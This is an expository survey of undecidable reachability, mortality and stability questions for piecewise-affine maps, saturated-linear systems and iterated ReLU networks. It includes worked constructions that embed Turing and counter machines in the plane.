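# Undecidable reachability in low-dimensional piecewise-affine maps and saturated-linear networks

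## Iterated maps, and what it means that a question about them is undecidable

A discrete-time dynamical system consists of a space of states and a map f that sends each state to the next one. From a starting state x₀, the rule xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ) produces the sequence x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)) and so on, called the trajectory of x₀. Examples include a loop in a computer program and a robot whose controller issues a new command at every clock tick. Computing the first thousand states of a trajectory only requires applying f repeatedly. Questions without a time limit, such as whether the trajectory ever enters some forbidden region, can be much harder. For some families of very simple maps, such a question is undecidable, which means that no computer program answers it correctly in every case.

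Piecewise-affine maps are among the simplest maps with this property. They apply one of finitely many affine formulas, depending on where the state lies. Small neural networks that take their own output as their next input belong to the same family. The subject has practical relevance because a neural network that steers a machine forms a loop with it, and a claim that this loop never reaches a dangerous state must hold however long the loop runs.

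### Maps built from affine pieces

A map f from Rⁿ to itself is piecewise affine if finitely many regions cover the space, each region is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities, and on each region f(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A and vector b may differ between regions. The map may jump at a border between regions. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues point out in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* that undecidability is much harder to prove for continuous maps. The entries of A and b are rational numbers, so a finite text can describe the map and an ordinary computer can iterate it without rounding. Allowing arbitrary real entries would change the problem, because a single real number can encode an infinite table of answers.

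A saturated-linear system is the iteration x → σ(Ax), where A is a square matrix and σ clips each coordinate to the interval [−1, 1], replacing values above 1 with 1 and values below −1 with −1. There is no constant term b, so the origin maps to itself and A alone describes the entire system.

A ReLU network is a feedforward neural network whose hidden units compute ReLU(s) = max(0, s), where s is an affine function of the unit's inputs. Each layer computes a continuous piecewise-affine map, and so does the whole network, because composing such maps gives another. The width of the network is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. Width is distinct from the dimension of the state, so a network that acts on points of the plane can have layers a hundred units wide. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study the system xₖ₊₁ = N(xₖ) for one fixed ReLU network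 N. They note that this is the same as a recurrent network with no external input, or a very deep network that repeats one block of weights.

The saturated-linear and ReLU maps are close relatives, because

σ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

For x = 3 the right side is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. For x between −1 and 1 the second term is zero and the rest equals x. Below −1 the first two terms are both zero, which leaves −1. Two ReLU units can therefore replace one clipping unit. Conversely, (σ(2x − 1) + 1)/2 equals ReLU(x) for every x ≤ 1, and rescaling moves that limit to any chosen bound. So on a bounded region, clipping units and ReLU units can compute the same maps, provided the clipping units may have constant terms. The pure form σ(Ax) has no constant terms, and removing them takes extra work.

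### Questions about one start and about every start

Here fᵗ means the map f applied t times. Point-to-point reachability is the question of whether, given f, a start x₀ and a target y, fᵗ(x₀) = y for some t ≥ 0. In point-to-set reachability, the target is a region instead of a point. Verification usually needs sets for both the start and the target. In the formulation of Bournez and colleagues, the input is a network and two convex regions, and the question is whether any point of the first region has an iterate in the second. If the second region contains the dangerous states, a "no" answer means the system is safe.

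Other questions concern all trajectories at once. Suppose f(0) = 0, so the origin is a fixed point. The table lists four properties that f may have and shows which of them hold for two simple maps of the line. The first map sends x to x/2, and the second doubles x when |x| < 1 and sends every other x to 0.

| Property | Condition | Halving | Doubling, then 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilpotence | one fixed number of steps takes every start to the origin | no | no |
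| Mortality | every start reaches the origin after finitely many steps | no | yes |
| Global convergence | every trajectory tends to the origin | yes | yes |
| Global asymptotic stability | every trajectory tends to the origin, and those that start near it stay near it | yes | no |

The doubling map is mortal because any nonzero starting point grows until its absolute value exceeds 1, then drops to 0. It is not nilpotent because points closer to 0 take longer to reach it, so no fixed number of steps is enough for all of them. It is also not stable, because every nonzero point near 0 first moves away. Nilpotence implies mortality, and both mortality and global asymptotic stability imply global convergence. Blondel and colleagues remark that no other implications hold between these properties in general.

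For continuous maps, nilpotence implies global asymptotic stability. If in addition the state space is compact (for a subset of Rⁿ, closed and bounded) and some open neighbourhood O of the origin collapses to the origin within a fixed number j of steps, all four properties are equivalent, so a single construction can settle all four questions. To see the equivalence, suppose global convergence holds. Then every trajectory enters O at some time. For each t, the starting points whose trajectories lie in O at time t form an open set, and these sets together cover the space. By compactness, finitely many of them cover it, so every trajectory enters O within some fixed number p of steps. After p + j steps every trajectory is at the origin, which is nilpotence.

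### Machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding a symbol from a finite alphabet. At each step it scans one square. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. When no instruction applies, it halts. The state, the tape contents and the position on the tape form the machine's configuration. Since each configuration determines the next, a Turing machine is a discrete-time dynamical system, and Hainry (2009) writes it as a map on triples of whole numbers in *Decidability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*. For any program in an ordinary programming language, there is a Turing machine that performs the same computation.

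A two-counter machine can imitate any Turing machine, as Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s, even though its memory is only a pair of non-negative integers and its instructions can only add 1, subtract 1 or test for zero. The construction starts with three counters. Two of them store the two halves of the tape as whole numbers, so writing and erasing symbols become multiplication and division by a constant. Loops of single steps perform these operations, using the third counter as scratch space. The values of the three counters, a, b and c, are then stored in one counter as the number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ, with a second counter as working space. Adding 1 to a doubles this number, and a is zero exactly when the number is odd. The imitation is enormously slower than the original machine, but this does not matter for questions without a time limit.

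The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program and its input, whether the program ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then loops forever if p would halt, and halts if p would not. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

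Undecidability means that no single method gives the correct answer for every one of infinitely many instances. For one machine and one input, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, gives the example of a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew whether it halts, but Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem a few years later showed that it runs forever. Similarly, an undecidability theorem about neural controllers does not rule out a proof that a particular trained controller is safe.

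The infinitely many instances can all come from a single map, with only the starting point varying. Bell (2026), in *An undecidable problem in dynamics*, recalls that a universal program takes another program and its input as data and runs it, so the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed machine whose input varies. Reachability is therefore undecidable for any single map that simulates a universal machine.

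Undecidability differs from chaos in kind, not just in degree. Moore compares the two using the horseshoe map, a standard chaotic map of the plane. Each point of its invariant set corresponds to a two-sided infinite string of digits, and the map shifts the string by one place. Small errors in the starting point grow because the shift moves distant digits towards the centre. But someone who knows the starting point exactly can predict its whole future, because the digit at place i after t steps is the digit that was originally at place i + t. Exact knowledge of the starting point gives no such shortcut for a map that simulates a Turing machine.

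### Reduction, and answers that only come one way

Transferring undecidability from one problem to another requires a reduction, which is a computable translation of instances of the first problem into instances of the second that preserves the answer. An algorithm for the second problem could then decide the first by running on the translated instances.

A piecewise-affine map can simulate a two-counter machine. The point (q, a, b) represents the machine's configuration, where q is the number of the current instruction and a and b are the counters. Suppose instruction 3 is "if a is zero, go to instruction 7; otherwise subtract 1 from a and go to instruction 4". The map adds (4, 0, 0) to the state on the region where q = 3 and a = 0, and adds (1, −1, 0) on the region where q = 3 and a ≥ 1. Every other instruction also becomes one or two pieces, and points outside all these regions stay where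 they are. The machine halts exactly if the trajectory of its starting configuration enters the region for the halting instruction. So point-to-set reachability is undecidable for piecewise-affine maps in three dimensions, even when every piece is a translation. The construction is crude because the counters may grow without limit and the map is discontinuous. Two dimensions and a bounded region are enough if the digits of two numbers encode a Turing machine's tape.

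Reachability is undecidable for these maps, but with rational data it is semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm halts with "yes" on exactly the yes-instances. The algorithm follows the trajectory exactly and stops with "yes" if it meets the target. If the trajectory never does, the algorithm runs forever. If non-reachability were also semi-decidable, one could decide reachability by running the two algorithms side by side until one stopped. Non-reachability is therefore not even semi-decidable. Since a system is safe when it never reaches a bad state, no algorithm can confirm safety in exactly the safe cases. This also limits certificates, which are finite proofs of safety that a computer can check. If every safe system had a certificate of some fixed kind, trying all candidates in turn would semi-decide safety. So for any kind of certificate, some safe systems have none.

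For saturated-linear systems, by contrast, a search will eventually confirm stability if it holds, but may never confirm instability. Blondel and colleagues give a procedure, which they credit to Eduardo Sontag, that halts exactly when x → σ(Ax) is globally asymptotically stable. It first checks that all eigenvalues of A have modulus below 1. Then it computes the successive images of the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ and stops when one of them lies strictly inside the cube. After that point no clipping occurs, so the system follows x → Ax and every trajectory converges to the origin.

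With a limit T on the number of steps, reachability between polyhedral regions becomes decidable. A trajectory of length T can pass through only finitely many sequences of regions, and each sequence gives a system of linear inequalities to solve. Complexity classes describe how much time or memory such problems require. NP contains the problems whose yes-instances have a short proof that a computer can check in time polynomial in the length of the input. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. NEXP is defined like NP, but allows exponential proof length and checking time. PSPACE contains NP and is contained in NEXP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it efficiently.

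### What happens without the switch

The counter machine's test for zero became a border between two regions. A map with a single piece, f(x) = Ax + b, has no borders, and much of the difficulty disappears. An extra coordinate that always equals 1 absorbs b, so we need only consider x → Ax. Point-to-point reachability for this map is the orbit problem, which asks whether, given a rational square matrix A and rational vectors x and y, there is an n ≥ 0 with Aⁿx = y. Harrison posed it in 1969. It stayed open for over ten years, until Kannan and Lipton found a polynomial-time algorithm for it (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2013, *On the Complexity of the Orbit Problem*).

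In *The Orbit Problem* (2009), Lipton explains the intuition that the vectors x, Ax, A²x, … eventually become much "bigger" than y, at which point the search can stop. This requires a proof that the trajectory cannot go far away and come back. Length alone is also too coarse a measure of size. For example, the matrix with rows (3/5, −4/5) and (4/5, 3/5) rotates the plane, so every point on the trajectory starting at (1, 0) lies at distance 1 from the origin. But in lowest terms both coordinates of the nth point have denominator 5ⁿ. A target whose coordinates have denominator 125 can therefore only match at n = 3, so it is enough to check that point.

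The target matters a great deal, though. Deciding whether the trajectory ever meets a given hyperplane through the origin, a flat subspace of one dimension less than the whole, is the Skolem problem. It is equivalent to deciding whether a sequence contains a zero when each term is a fixed linear combination of the d terms before it, as in the Fibonacci numbers. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) reports that the problem is decidable for d up to 4 and open from 5 on. The open cases have not been proved undecidable, and there is some reason to think that an algorithm exists. The positions of the zeros always form finitely many arithmetic progressions plus a finite set, and an algorithm can compute the progressions, as Karimov, Kelmendi and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Decidable about Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems?* Only the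 finite set is not known to be computable. A Turing machine, by contrast, can visit its halting region, or any other, in far less orderly patterns.

Karimov and colleagues also describe a linear system as a while loop without branches. A piecewise-affine map adds an if-statement to the body of the loop, and the region containing the state determines which line runs. With affine formulas and a single starting point, a computation needs this branching. Bell obtains undecidability without branching, from a single quadratic map of 17-dimensional space, by starting from a whole surface of points instead of one.

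### From particles to networks

The idea that a system with very few coordinates can compute goes back to physics. Moore described a particle that bounces between finitely many mirrors, some of them parabolic, so that its motion carries out the steps of a Turing machine. He based this on generalized shifts, a class of maps on infinite strings, each equivalent to a piecewise-linear map of the plane; a longer paper followed in 1991. In the same year Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, built a neural network of fewer than 100,000 units that simulates a universal Turing machine. Its units clip to [0, 1] instead of [−1, 1], but a change of scale removes this difference. A year later Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, needed only about 1,000 units and showed that the simulation can run in linear time; the journal version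 appeared in 1995. Such a network is a piecewise-linear map in a space of many dimensions. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, proved that two dimensions suffice for universal computation, though they needed more complicated maps in one dimension. All of these constructions use the trajectory of one well-chosen starting point. In 2001 Blondel and colleagues extended undecidability to the behaviour of all trajectories of a saturated-linear system, proving Sontag's conjecture that no algorithm decides whether such a system is globally asymptotically stable.

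## A Turing machine inside a two-dimensional map

Unlike the counter machine in three dimensions, a Turing machine fits into the unit square, with its tape stored in the digits of two numbers. A cut just to the left of the scanned square divides the tape into two halves, one for each number. The right half begins with the scanned symbol, and the left half begins with that symbol's left neighbour and runs outwards. Each half is a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item on top. When the head moves one square to the right, the machine takes the top symbol off the right stack and puts the symbol it has just written on top of the left stack. When the head moves to the left, the top symbol of the left stack moves to the top of the right stack. *On the computational power of dynamical systems and hybrid systems* (Bournez and Cosnard, 1996) uses machines in this two-stack form.

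Hainry stores the two halves of the tape as whole numbers, with the scanned symbol included in the left half and the right half written backwards. A tape that reads 1 3 2 5 0 1, with the head on the 5, becomes the pair 1325 and 10. The symbol nearest the head is the last digit of each number, so reading the scanned symbol means taking the remainder of the left number on division by 10. No finite set of affine pieces computes that remainder for all whole numbers. If the symbol nearest the head is instead the first digit after the decimal point, a comparison is enough to read it, because that digit is 5 exactly when the number is at least 0.5 and less than 0.6. The numbers also stay between 0 and 1, however much of the tape the machine uses.

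### Why only even digits

Suppose the machine has n symbols 0, 1, …, n − 1, where 0 is the blank, and m states 0, 1, …, m − 1, where 0 is the halting state. Blondel and colleagues turn a half-tape a₀a₁a₂… into the number

x = Σ 2aⱼ/(2n)ʲ⁺¹ = 2a₀/(2n) + 2a₁/(2n)² + 2a₂/(2n)³ + …

Its digits in base 2n are 2a₀, 2a₁, 2a₂ and so on, all of them even. If x₁ encodes the right half and x₂ the left half, the configuration with state q becomes the point

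(q/m + x₁/m, x₂).

The states divide the unit square into m vertical strips, and x₁ determines the position across the strip.

Ordinary base-n digits would cause two problems. With n = 2, the half-tapes 1000… and 0111… would both become 1/2, so the point would not determine the scanned symbol. The interval of numbers that start with 0 would also touch the interval of those that start with 1. The two intervals generally need different affine formulas, which would disagree at the shared endpoint and make the map discontinuous. In base 4 with digits 0 and 2, the numbers that start with 0 lie in [0, 1/4] and those that start with 2 lie in [1/2, 3/4]. No code lies between these intervals, so a continuous map can change from one formula to the other there. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability for Piecewise Affine Systems* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) uses base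 5 with digits 1 and 4 to get the same kind of spacing.

With this encoding, almost every point of the square encodes nothing. Requiring each further digit to be even halves the set that remains, so the numbers whose first k digits are all even occupy a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the unit interval. In the limit only a Cantor set remains, which has total length zero and gaps at every scale. The points that encode nothing don't affect a trajectory that starts at the code of a configuration, because every step leads to another code, but they are a serious obstacle for questions about all starting points.

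Moore (1998), in *Dynamical recognizers*, points out that if any encoding were allowed, even the identity map could "compute" everything, because the encoding could already contain the answer. For example, one could encode every program that halts as 1 and every other program as 0. He proposes that a reasonable encoding should consist of reasonable maps, applied one after another as the input symbols are read. The digit encoding meets this standard, since putting the symbol a on top of a half-tape is the affine map x → (x + 2a)/(2n). Blank squares add nothing to the sum, so a tape with finitely many non-blank squares has a code with rational coordinates that can be computed by hand.

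### One step of the machine

The state q and the scanned symbol α determine the machine's next action. If the head moves left, the symbol β to the left of the head becomes the scanned symbol, so the formula for the new point depends on β as well. All configurations that share q, α and β have their codes in the box

[q/m + 2α/(2mn), q/m + (2α + 1)/(2mn)] × [2β/(2n), (2β + 1)/(2n)].

Reading the tape therefore means finding the box that contains the point. If the instruction is to write α′ and go to state q′, the new point is (q′/m + x₁′/m, x₂′), where x₁′ and x₂′ are as follows.

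| Head | x₁′ | x₂′ |
|---|---|---|
| moves right | 2n·x₁ − 2α | x₂/(2n) + 2α′/(2n) |
| moves left | x₁/(2n) + 2β/(2n) + 2(α′ − α)/(2n)² | 2n·x₂ − 2β |
| stays | x₁ + 2(α′ − α)/(2n) | x₂ |

In the first row, multiplying x₁ by 2n moves its digits one place to the left. This puts the digit 2α in front of the point, and subtracting 2α removes it. Dividing x₂ by 2n frees its first place for the new digit 2α′. A move to the left exchanges the roles of the two coordinates, with a correction because the machine replaces α with α′ before placing β in front of it. Within one box, α, β, α′ and q′ are constant, so each row is an affine formula.

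Take n = 2 and m = 3, so that the base is 4. Let the machine be in state 1 with right half 1000… and left half 1100…. Then x₁ = 2/4 = 0.5 and x₂ = 2/4 + 2/16 = 0.625, and the configuration is the point (1/3 + 0.5/3, 0.625) = (0.5, 0.625). It lies in the box [1/2, 7/12] × [1/2, 3/4], which belongs to q = 1, α = 1 and β = 1. Suppose the instruction for state 1 and symbol 1 is to write 0, move the head right and go to state 2. The first row gives

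x₁′ = 4 × 0.5 − 2 = 0 and x₂′ = 0.625/4 + 0 = 0.15625,

so the new point is (2/3, 0.15625). Since 0.15625 = 0/4 + 2/16 + 2/64, the new left half is 0110…, the old one with the freshly written 0 on top.

On this box, the map sends the point (u, v) to (4u − 4/3, v/4). This makes the box four times as wide and a quarter as high, and its image is [2/3, 1] × [1/8, 3/16]. The image spans the full width of the strip for state 2 because any symbol could now be under the head. Its height is small because the top two symbols of the left half are now known.

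A second step moves the head back. Suppose the instruction for state 2 and symbol 0 is to write 1, move left and go to state 1. Here α = 0, α′ = 1 and β = 0, so the second row gives x₁′ = 2/16 = 0.125 and x₂′ = 4 × 0.15625 = 0.625. The point moves to (0.375, 0.625), whose left half is again 1100… and right half is 0100….

The map has one formula for each combination of a non-halting state and two symbols, so there are (m − 1)n² active boxes. The example has 2 × 4 = 8, plus four boxes for the halting state, which need no formula. Each box measures 1/12 by 1/4, so the active boxes cover a sixth of the square.

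Each application of the map carries out one step of the machine. This is the strictest of the notions of simulation that Bournez and Cosnard compare. A looser one lets the simulating system take several steps for each step of the machine.

### From halting to reachability

In the halting state the first coordinate is at most (2n − 1)/(2mn), or 1/4 in the example. In every other state it is at least 1/m, or 1/3 in the example. So the trajectory of a starting configuration enters the rectangle

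R = [0, (2n − 1)/(2mn)] × [0, 1]

exactly when the machine halts. A program can write down the boxes and formulas from the machine's table of instructions, and the starting point from its input. This is a reduction from the halting problem, and it proves that point-to-set reachability is undecidable for piecewise-affine maps of the plane.

A machine may leave anything on its tape when it halts, so the final points are scattered over R. To obtain a single target point, we modify the machine so that it starts with a marker at each end of the written part of the tape and pushes a marker outwards whenever the head reaches it. Where the old machine would halt, the new one moves to the left marker, erases everything from there through the right marker, and only then enters state 0. The new machine needs a few extra symbols and states, but it halts on the same inputs as the old one. It always halts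 in state 0 on a blank tape, and the code of this configuration is the point (0, 0). Therefore no algorithm can decide, given a piecewise-affine map of the plane and a rational starting point, whether the trajectory reaches the origin. Blondel and colleagues treat this fact as well known and use it as background for their theorems about all trajectories.

The correspondence also shows how hard reachability is when the number of steps is limited. Bazille and colleagues note that deciding whether one point reaches another within the limit is P-complete, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Any method is therefore unlikely to be much faster than following the trajectory, even on a parallel computer.

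When the starting point can be anywhere in a given region, the time-limited question becomes NP-complete, already in two dimensions, provided the time limit is written in unary. Bazille and colleagues prove hardness from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total B. The second coordinate of the starting point lists the choices as base-5 digits, 4 for taking a number and 1 for skipping it. The first coordinate holds the position in the list and the running sum. Each step removes one choice from the second coordinate and updates the sum, which is capped at B + 1. The starting region contains every possible list of choices, so some starting point reaches the sum B exactly when a suitable selection exists. Regions have to be polyhedra, however, so most points in the starting region encode no list of choices. The difficult part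 of the proof is ensuring that the map never takes these points to the target.

### Making the map continuous

So far the map is defined only on the active boxes. Its values elsewhere don't affect trajectories that start at a code. The simplest extension, which sends all other points to the origin, is discontinuous at the edges of the boxes, so no ReLU network can compute it. Blondel and colleagues instead fill the gaps with a function built only from affine maps and the clipping function σ.

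Their building block is a steep ramp. For a number a and a width ε > 0, the function

h(x) = σ(1 + 2(x − a)/ε)

equals 1 for x ≥ a and −1 for x ≤ a − ε, and rises in a straight line in between. Its mirror image equals 1 to the left of a chosen number and falls to −1 on the right. A box has four sides, and one ramp for each side gives four values, whose sum is s. On the box itself all four are 1, so s = 4. Let d be the distance between the two closest boxes, and take ε = d/2. At any point of another box, at least one of the four ramps has already dropped to −1, and s is at most 2. The box detector

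ψ = σ(1 + 2(s − 4))

is then 1 on its own box and −1 on all the others.

Detectors can switch the formulas on and off. Let there be N active boxes, with formula fᵢ and detector ψᵢ for box i, and define

g(x) = σ(N − 1 + Σᵢ σ(σ(fᵢ(x)) + ψᵢ(x) − 1)),

where x is now a point of the plane and the constants and detectors act on both coordinates. Suppose x lies in box 1. Then ψ₁(x) − 1 = 0, and the first term of the sum is f₁(x), which clipping leaves alone because the images of the boxes lie inside the unit square. For each other box, ψᵢ(x) − 1 = −2. Adding a number between −1 and 1 gives at most −1, so the term clips to exactly −1. These N − 1 terms cancel the constant N − 1, and g(x) = f₁(x), as required.

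In the example with eight boxes, d is 1/12, so each ramp rises from −1 to 1 over a width of 1/24, with slope 48. In general the slope is 8mn, so larger machines need steeper ramps. If the boxes touched, d would be zero and no finite slope would be enough.

The formula makes the erasing machine unnecessary. At a halting point every detector gives −1, so all N terms are −1 and g equals (−1, −1). This corner is far from all the boxes, so every detector gives −1 there too, and g maps the corner to itself. The machine therefore halts exactly when the trajectory under g reaches (−1, −1), whatever is on the tape.

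Since two ReLU units can replace one clipping unit, g is a ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs. Point-to-point reachability is therefore undecidable for continuous piecewise-affine maps of the plane, and for ReLU networks that repeatedly take their own two outputs as inputs. The network built directly from the formula for the eight boxes has 48 clipping units in its first layer, six for each box, or 96 ReLU units. Bournez and colleagues use much narrower networks, of width 4.

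Cosnard, Garzon and Koiran (1993), in *Computability properties of low-dimensional dynamical systems*, gave an early version of the universality theorem for the plane. Bazille and colleagues credit the journal version with proving that reachability between regions is undecidable for continuous maps. They add that this problem is complete for the semi-decidable problems, so any problem whose "yes" answers can be confirmed by a search can be translated into whether one region reaches another.

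### One fixed map

The reductions above build a new map for each machine. Applying the construction to a universal machine produces a single map g with a fixed, finite list of rational coefficients. The list need not be very long, because Marvin Minsky described a universal machine in 1962 with only seven states and four symbols. With a separate halting state, this machine gives 7 × 16 = 112 active boxes.

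The digits of the starting point's two rational coordinates now encode both the program and its input, so all the difficulty lies in those coordinates. Studying the map beforehand does not help, because the undecidability result already covers algorithms that have any finite list of facts about the map built in. Moore states the same result in terms of basins of attraction. No algorithm can decide whether a given point belongs to the set of starting points that eventually enter the halting block.

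The restriction to rational data also matters here. Bournez and Cosnard study automata that can replace the contents of a stack, in a single step, with a fixed and possibly infinite word. Such a word can list all the members of any set of strings in order of length. The automaton recognises the set by searching the list until it finds the input or passes all strings of the input's length, which takes exponential time. Bournez and Cosnard prove that iterated one-to-one piecewise-linear maps, without the restriction to rational data, have exactly the power of these automata.

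### Generalised shifts, and how this differs from chaos

Moore arrived at planar maps by changing how the horseshoe map shifts its two-sided string of digits. In a generalised shift, a few cells around the centre of the string determine which symbols replace them and how far the string then shifts left or right. His example uses binary digits and depends on three cells, one to the left of the central point and two to the right. In the string …0001.1000… these cells are 1.10. The rule replaces them with 0.11, which gives …0000.1100…, and then shifts the string one place to the left. This restores the original string, which is therefore a fixed point.

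The halves of the string to the left and right of the central point give the two coordinates of a point in the plane, which turns a generalised shift into a piecewise-linear map. Moore's example has eight blocks, one for each possible content of the three cells. Because the Cantor set leaves gaps between the blocks, he could also smooth out the jumps. To turn a Turing machine into a generalised shift, he writes its internal state on the tape as an extra symbol next to the scanned one. In the encoding above, the term q/m similarly stores the state, in effect as an extra leading digit of the first coordinate.

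Knowing the starting point exactly is enough to predict the horseshoe but not a generalised shift, which can rewrite the digits as well as move them. The horseshoe's periodic points are also easy to list, since they correspond to the periodic strings.

The undecidability does not come from sensitivity to small errors. In Moore's example, nearby points move apart more slowly than exponentially, because shifts to the left and right partly cancel. In his simulations, the total shift grew irregularly, like the distance covered by a diffusing particle. By the usual measure, this map is less chaotic than the horseshoe, yet maps of the same class can simulate any Turing machine. Moore applies Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost every question about the set of inputs on which a program halts. It is undecidable whether a given point is periodic under such a map, and also whether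 the map is chaotic in the sense that the total shift grows without bound.

In one sense, strong chaos also hinders computation. In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) call a simulation robust if each configuration corresponds to a region of points rather than a single point, so that a small enough error in the starting point does no harm. They see no obvious way to make Moore's planar construction robust, but they build a smooth, invertible map of a disc that simulates a universal machine robustly. They also prove that no Axiom A diffeomorphism, a class of smooth, invertible maps that includes the most uniformly chaotic ones, can simulate a universal machine robustly.

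The proof is a counting argument. For every number k, a universal machine can imitate a machine with k configurations that never change. A robust simulation turns these into k separate regions, each mapped into itself by some iterate of the map. In an Axiom A system, recurrent motion occurs only in a fixed, finite number of basic sets, and each of the k regions must contain at least one of them, which is impossible once k exceeds the number of basic sets.

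## Mortality and stability in two and three dimensions

A reachability problem has a given starting point, whose digits can encode a program and its input. Mortality and stability depend on what happens from every starting point, so a single run of a machine is not enough to decide whether they hold.

The halting problem concerns runs that start in the machine's initial state with a finite input on an otherwise blank tape. The unit square also contains codes of configurations that no such run produces, such as one in the middle of a subroutine with an infinite pattern on the tape. A machine that halts on its input may run forever from such a configuration. For example, a routine that moves right until it finds a 1 never stops on a tape without 1s. The map also needs values at the points that encode nothing, and a poor choice there could create endless trajectories unrelated to the machine.

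### Machines that halt from every configuration

A Turing machine is mortal if it halts from every configuration, whatever its state and whatever is on the tape, including infinitely many non-blank symbols. Philip Hooper proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine is mortal. (Matrix mortality is a different problem, which asks whether some product of given matrices is zero; Quartz, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices*, settled its last open dimension.)

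Blondel, Bournez and colleagues give a full proof for counter machines, much shorter than Hooper's, in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*. From a counter machine M and a starting configuration s, they build a machine M′ with two extra counters. W holds the number of steps left in the current run, and V counts the steps used so far. Before each instruction of M, M′ adds 1 to V and subtracts 1 from W. When W reaches zero, M′ returns M to configuration s, sets W to twice V (or to 2 if V is zero), resets V to zero and starts again.

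If M never halts from s, then M′ restarts forever. If M halts from s after k steps, then M′ halts from every configuration, because it either halts within its current budget or uses it up and runs M from s, with a budget that doubles at each restart and eventually exceeds k. So M′ is mortal exactly when M halts from s. Minsky's construction then reduces the counters to two by encoding their values as exponents of distinct primes.

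The same trick does not transfer directly to Turing machines, because a Turing machine would have to store the budget as a stretch of tape between markers. If a marker is missing, the machine's search for it never ends.

### One bound for all configurations

For every mortal Turing machine, there is a number k such that the machine halts within k steps from every configuration, so mortality and nilpotence coincide for Turing machines. Blondel and colleagues derive this from the compactness argument for continuous maps, treating two configurations as close if they have the same state and agree on many squares around the head, but it can also be proved directly.

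Suppose M has no such bound. Then for every k there is a configuration cₖ from which M runs for at least k steps. Infinitely many of these configurations share the same state and scanned symbol. Among those, infinitely many also agree on the two neighbouring squares, and among those, infinitely many agree on the next two, and so on. This fixes a state and a symbol for every square, which defines a configuration c. If M halted from c after t steps, its head would have stayed within t squares of its starting position. But some cₖ with k > t agrees with c on all those squares, so M would halt from cₖ after t steps as well, which contradicts the choice of cₖ. So M runs forever from c and is not mortal.

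This makes mortality semi-decidable. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, an algorithm can run M for k steps from every state and every possible content of the 2k + 1 squares around the head, which is a finite number of cases, and stop once M halts in all of them. Mortality is undecidable by Hooper's theorem, so immortality is not semi-decidable. No algorithm can compute an upper bound on k from the description of M either, because checking all cases up to that bound would decide mortality.

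Counter machines have no such uniform bound. A loop that counts down from *a* takes *a* steps, so it is mortal without being nilpotent. The same is true of some piecewise-affine functions on the integers. Ben-Amram (2013), in *Mortality of Iterated Piecewise Affine Functions over the Integers*, proves that mortality for piecewise-affine functions on the integers is also undecidable, and Π⁰₂-complete, in two or more dimensions. This makes it as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input, a problem for which no search can confirm either answer in general. His proofs use variants of the Collatz problem, which asks whether every positive integer eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number x by 3x + 1.

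### The plane, when the map may jump

Given Hooper's theorem, the two-dimensional case requires only one change to the map of the previous section. Let f apply the usual affine formula on each active box and send every other point to the origin. Every active box lies in the region u ≥ 1/m, where u is the first coordinate and m is the number of states, so f sends a neighbourhood of the origin to the origin.

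Most points of an active box are not codes, because an odd digit follows their valid first digits. In the example with two symbols and three states, the point (0.55, 0.625) lies in the box for state 1 and has x₁ = 0.65, whose base-4 digits begin 2, 2, 1. The instruction for this box moves the head right and sends the point to (0.867, 0.156) in state 2, where x₁ = 0.6. If the next instruction also moves right, x₁ becomes 0.4, which lies in the gap between 1/4 and 1/2, so the map sends the point to the origin one step later.

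We can decode such a point by reading each half-tape up to its first invalid digit and filling the rest with blanks. While the trajectory stays in the active boxes, the decoded configurations follow a run of M. An invalid digit makes no difference unless M reaches it, in which case the point is outside the boxes and dies. The only exception is a point exactly on the right edge of a box, which a move to the right can place on the border of the next state's strip, as if M had changed state spontaneously. This can happen only once in a trajectory, because afterwards x₁ contains only valid digits.

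If M is mortal with bound k, every trajectory leaves the active boxes within 2k steps, allowing for one such slip, and reaches the origin one step later. So f is nilpotent, hence mortal and globally convergent. It is also globally asymptotically stable, because f maps points near the origin directly to it. If M runs forever from some configuration, the trajectory of that configuration's code stays in the active boxes, so it stays at least 1/m away from the origin and f has none of the four properties. An algorithm for any one of these properties would decide whether M is mortal, so all four are undecidable for piecewise-affine maps of the plane that may be discontinuous.

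The first proof of this theorem, in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems*, used two-counter machines and an encoding without gaps. Every number in [1 − 2⁻ʷ, 1 − 2⁻⁽ʷ⁺¹⁾) encodes the counter value w. Adding 1 to the counter halves the distance to 1, and subtracting 1 doubles it. For example, 0.8 encodes 2, and halving its distance to 1 gives 0.9, which encodes 3. The integer part of the first coordinate encodes the state q. Every point of the rectangle [0, m) × [0, 1) then encodes a configuration, and four pieces per state are enough.

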